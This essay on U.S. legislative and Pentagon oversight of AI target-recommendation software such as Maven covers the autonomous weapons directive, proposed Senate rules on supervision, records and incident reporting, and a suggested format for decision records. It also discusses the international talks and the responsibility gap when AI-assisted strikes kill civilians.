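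Congress has added reporting duties almost every year. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. Since the 2026 defence act, it must also notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified letter giving the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want a further notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because a temporary exception could otherwise continue unnoticed for years.

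None of this applies to a platform like Maven. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets its operator has selected is "semi-autonomous" and normally needs no senior approval. Software that recommends targets to the operator is even further from needing it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the wider problem that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For the people in the warehouse, the definition determines whether three senior officials have to see evidence about the system or none do.

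On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum that also told officials to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for a review every year, so even a good revision could be short-lived. Congress can prevent this only by putting the requirements into law.

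### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do that in its draft of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as the committee's first attempt at such regulation. The draft's stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also includes parts of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot.

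Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) sets rules for lethal autonomous weapons and for AI used in lethal targeting to support the validation of a target or the decision to attack it. The inclusion of targeting support is important because it would bring much of Maven's work under a statute.

Operators would have to be able to supervise a system during a mission, intervene or stop its use of force, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They would need enough information about its "decision logic" to oversee it. The system would also have to record target selection data, decision logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the attack. Commanders and operators would have to practise identifying targets manually and could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal.

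Senior officials would check each system before development and again before use, and each check would include a legal review. This would largely close the gap in Article 36 for American targeting software. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Staff would have to watch for changes in data and surroundings that could make a system fail.

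The draft also creates a central repository for incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would cover near misses, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. This is probably the most valuable provision for measuring error rates. If reviewers reject a furniture store as a target, that decision is normally recorded only in a log. The repository would let analysts compare it with similar cases from other commands, and they might notice a pattern, such as the program repeatedly selecting builders' yards.

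The wording has several weak points:

- The duties on supervision, intervention and records apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and some only "when appropriate given system design". A developer could design a system without a pause button and then argue that the design makes one inappropriate.
- The draft exempts systems "that are not weapon systems" from its main requirements. The exemption sits in a list of autonomous weapons, so the committee probably didn't mean it to cover decision support, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it does.
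- The draft sorts weapons by their risk to human life. It sorts other AI by whether it uses protected personal data or whether its failure would severely harm the mission. The death of civilians isn't part of that second test, and a program in the lower level faces only the testing requirements relevant to its job.
- A verification lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar" variant. If a retrained model counts as similar, the evidence may describe a program that nobody uses any more.
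- The covered functions begin with validation. Software that searches a city and proposes the warehouse in the first place works earlier, during target development, which the list doesn't mention.

A stricter bill from U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), does cover AI that generates, prioritises or recommends targets, but only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. It would require the system to show operators in near-real time how good and complete its data are, which is the kind of information an officer needs about an old database entry. Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, and it went to the committee.

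### What happened to the defence bill

The committee sent its draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, though it contained his provision, because of its cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. An attempt to open debate failed on 14 July. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records 50 votes for and 46 against, when 60 were needed.

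The House passed its own version on 22 July. An earlier draft of that version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and called for procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The draft required the Pentagon to write the policy, whereas the Senate committee wrote much of the policy itself.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own draft and the House bill. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee had released the final version the same day. Aviation Week described the text more cautiously in its headline, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the text, and the president had to sign it.

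Some provisions on testing survived the negotiations. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. It also keeps the Senate committee's proposed section on an alternative route for testing. It is unconfirmed whether section 1647 survived. Negotiators often soften or drop such provisions, so its rules on supervision, records and incidents should count as proposals.

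The 2026 defence act is already law, but its timetable is slow. Its framework for assessing AI models isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028, 22 months after the first strikes on Iran, to assess its major AI systems. Maven would almost certainly count as major, since the threshold is 500 users a year.

### A record that an investigator could use

Even if the records requirement became law, "decision logic" could mean almost anything. A contractor might save only a language model's account of why the warehouse looked suspicious, which may not be faithful. A more useful record for the warehouse might look like this:

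| Entry | Example | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Ranking program 4.2, installed on 3 May | Whether anyone had tested this version |
| Inputs with dates | Image from yesterday, phone record 14 months old, database entry last checked in 2019 | Which evidence was out of date |
| Score and threshold | 92 percent, with flags above 80 | Whether staff had lowered the threshold that week |
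| Alternatives | "Furniture store", and a similar building that scored 78 | What else the officer could have considered |
| Warnings | "Old entry", dismissed at 9.14 | Who knew about the problem |
| Reviewer | Name, role and a copy of the screen | What this person could have noticed |
| Time spent | Four minutes, one of three images opened | Whether a real check was possible |
| Overrides | Night-only restriction removed, with a reason | Who changed the conditions, and why |

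The platform should save copies of the evidence rather than links to it, because the database may change. The army should also keep a frozen copy of each model version. Investigators could then run the program again without the phone record and see whether the score falls to 48 percent. They would learn more from this than from a stored explanation. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the record should also include the settings that control this randomness.

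Storage is not a major obstacle. If each record were 100 megabytes, 1,000 targets a day would need 100 gigabytes, and a 38-day campaign would need 3.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Drone video would add a lot more, but the platform could limit this by saving only the clips that were available to the reviewer.

Recorded review times are easy to misread. One officer may leave a file open for twenty minutes while getting coffee, and another may spot a playground in ten seconds. If commanders start to reward long reviews, staff will leave files open. Review time is more informative alongside the images the reviewer opened and the share of deliberate test errors the reviewer caught. The platform should also record refused targets, since approvals alone can't show whether anyone ever rejected one.

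Officers may object that such records will make them delay strikes to protect themselves, and some probably would. Aviation handles this partly by keeping safety reports separate from punishment, and the Senate committee's repository could do the same for near misses. But an army can't promise immunity for every strike that kills civilians, so it would need separate rules for learning from errors and for investigating deaths.

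### Secrecy, ownership and a smaller testing office

Armies have good reasons to keep target records secret. An enemy could learn from a list of inputs which phones the army intercepts or how old its satellite images are. Under the Senate draft, the incident repository would follow the usual classification rules, so families and journalists would see none of it. The case for withholding totals is much weaker, because the number of new targets, the share that reviewers refused and the number of confirmed mistakes would reveal little about any one source. Congress could ask for these totals in the annual report that the draft requires until 2037.

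Ownership of the models is another obstacle, because a company may treat its training data and the numbers inside a model as trade secrets. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data can't check that the test data are new to the model, as the Pentagon's manual requires. Investigators could also be unable to check a model if its supplier withdraws an old version or a contract ends, as happened after the dispute with Anthropic.

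Congress has begun to address a related problem in equipment repair. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both the House and Senate drafts made "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These generally let the government use and share technical data for its own purposes while the company keeps the commercial rights. The Senate draft defined them more narrowly and did not address how they would pass down to subcontractors. The omission matters for systems like Maven, where Palantir supplies the platform and other companies supply the language models. Before signing each contract, when it has the most leverage, the Pentagon could still require what it needs: frozen copies, access for testers and a description of the training data.

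The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, after Hegseth had already halved its staff. The Senate draft would make the same office responsible for every covered weapon and targeting system. At the same cost per system, the office could examine one system for every three it examines now. Combined testing and simulation might make each examination cheaper, but the new duties would increase the number of examinations. If the office can't afford its own tests, it will have to rely on results from contractors, who want their systems approved.

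### The international talks

No treaty gives foreign governments, or anyone else, the right to inspect another army's targeting software, and no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. UN talks on these weapons have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of experts conducting the talks works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its latest mandate was to prepare the elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

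Many governments, with Austria among the most active, want binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Russia and India have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. China has supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons that few armies would want, such as systems that nobody can switch off. The United States has long preferred national reviews and voluntary commitments. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks by 166 votes to 3. A year later the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.

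Decision support falls outside these talks too. The General Assembly opened a second discussion in December 2024 with Resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution covers military AI in general and affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and this one doesn't require test results. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not endorse it.

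A broad treaty on decision support would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missiles. Smaller steps seem more realistic. Allies who share target files could refuse any that lack dates and sources, and a government that sells targeting software could make the sale conditional on legal reviews and decision records.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

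Some philosophers think better records would not solve the deepest problem, which is that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. In his view, the programmers don't choose the weapon's targets and can't predict them all, the commander can't control the choice either, and nobody can punish a machine. That leaves nobody responsible for the deaths, which others call the "responsibility gap". Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

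Responsibility can be hard to assign even with decision support, where an officer approves the target. Blaming the officer alone would be unfair if they had five seconds and a misleading summary. But the others can say in their defence that the program read the database correctly (the developer), that the platform gave no warning (the analyst), or that the file described a military building (the lawyer). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could be exposed if autonomous systems kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

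The military usually replies that the commander is responsible for everything the unit does, with or without AI. This is true within the military, where commanders lose their posts over mistakes they didn't make themselves, but command responsibility in criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. He is therefore liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and a staff officer who honestly believed that the warehouse held drones probably didn't commit one either.

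Commanders also have duties of their own. Suppose a test report warns that the program often mistakes builders' yards for barracks. A commander who has read the report and still uses the program in a district full of builders' yards, without further checks, has failed to take feasible precautions, whether or not any subordinate is guilty. The dispute over the Minab strike similarly depends on who had seen which warnings. Command responsibility and the duty to verify therefore cover more than Sparrow's argument suggests, if the report exists and someone can prove the commander received it.

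The law has never treated an honest mistake made up of many small failures as a war crime, and this gap is older than AI. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building. Sixteen service members faced discipline over the 2015 hospital attack in Afghanistan, but none faced criminal charges. A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty, though victims can seldom force it to pay.

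AI widens this old gap in two ways. It increases the number of honest mistakes along with the number of targets, and it spreads the work to company engineers outside the chain of command. Schiff's bill would address this by holding a designated commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, however much AI contributed. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. Someone would always be accountable, but for Maven in the Iran war, that might have been one admiral who was responsible for more than 13,000 targets and couldn't have read the files.

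An army could instead divide the duties before the war starts. One named person would certify that an entry's images are recent. Another would certify that testers have examined the model version for this kind of district. The approving officer would certify that an independent source supports the target. Each would answer only for something they could check. The senior commander would answer for the number of targets per reviewer, because no one lower down can change it.
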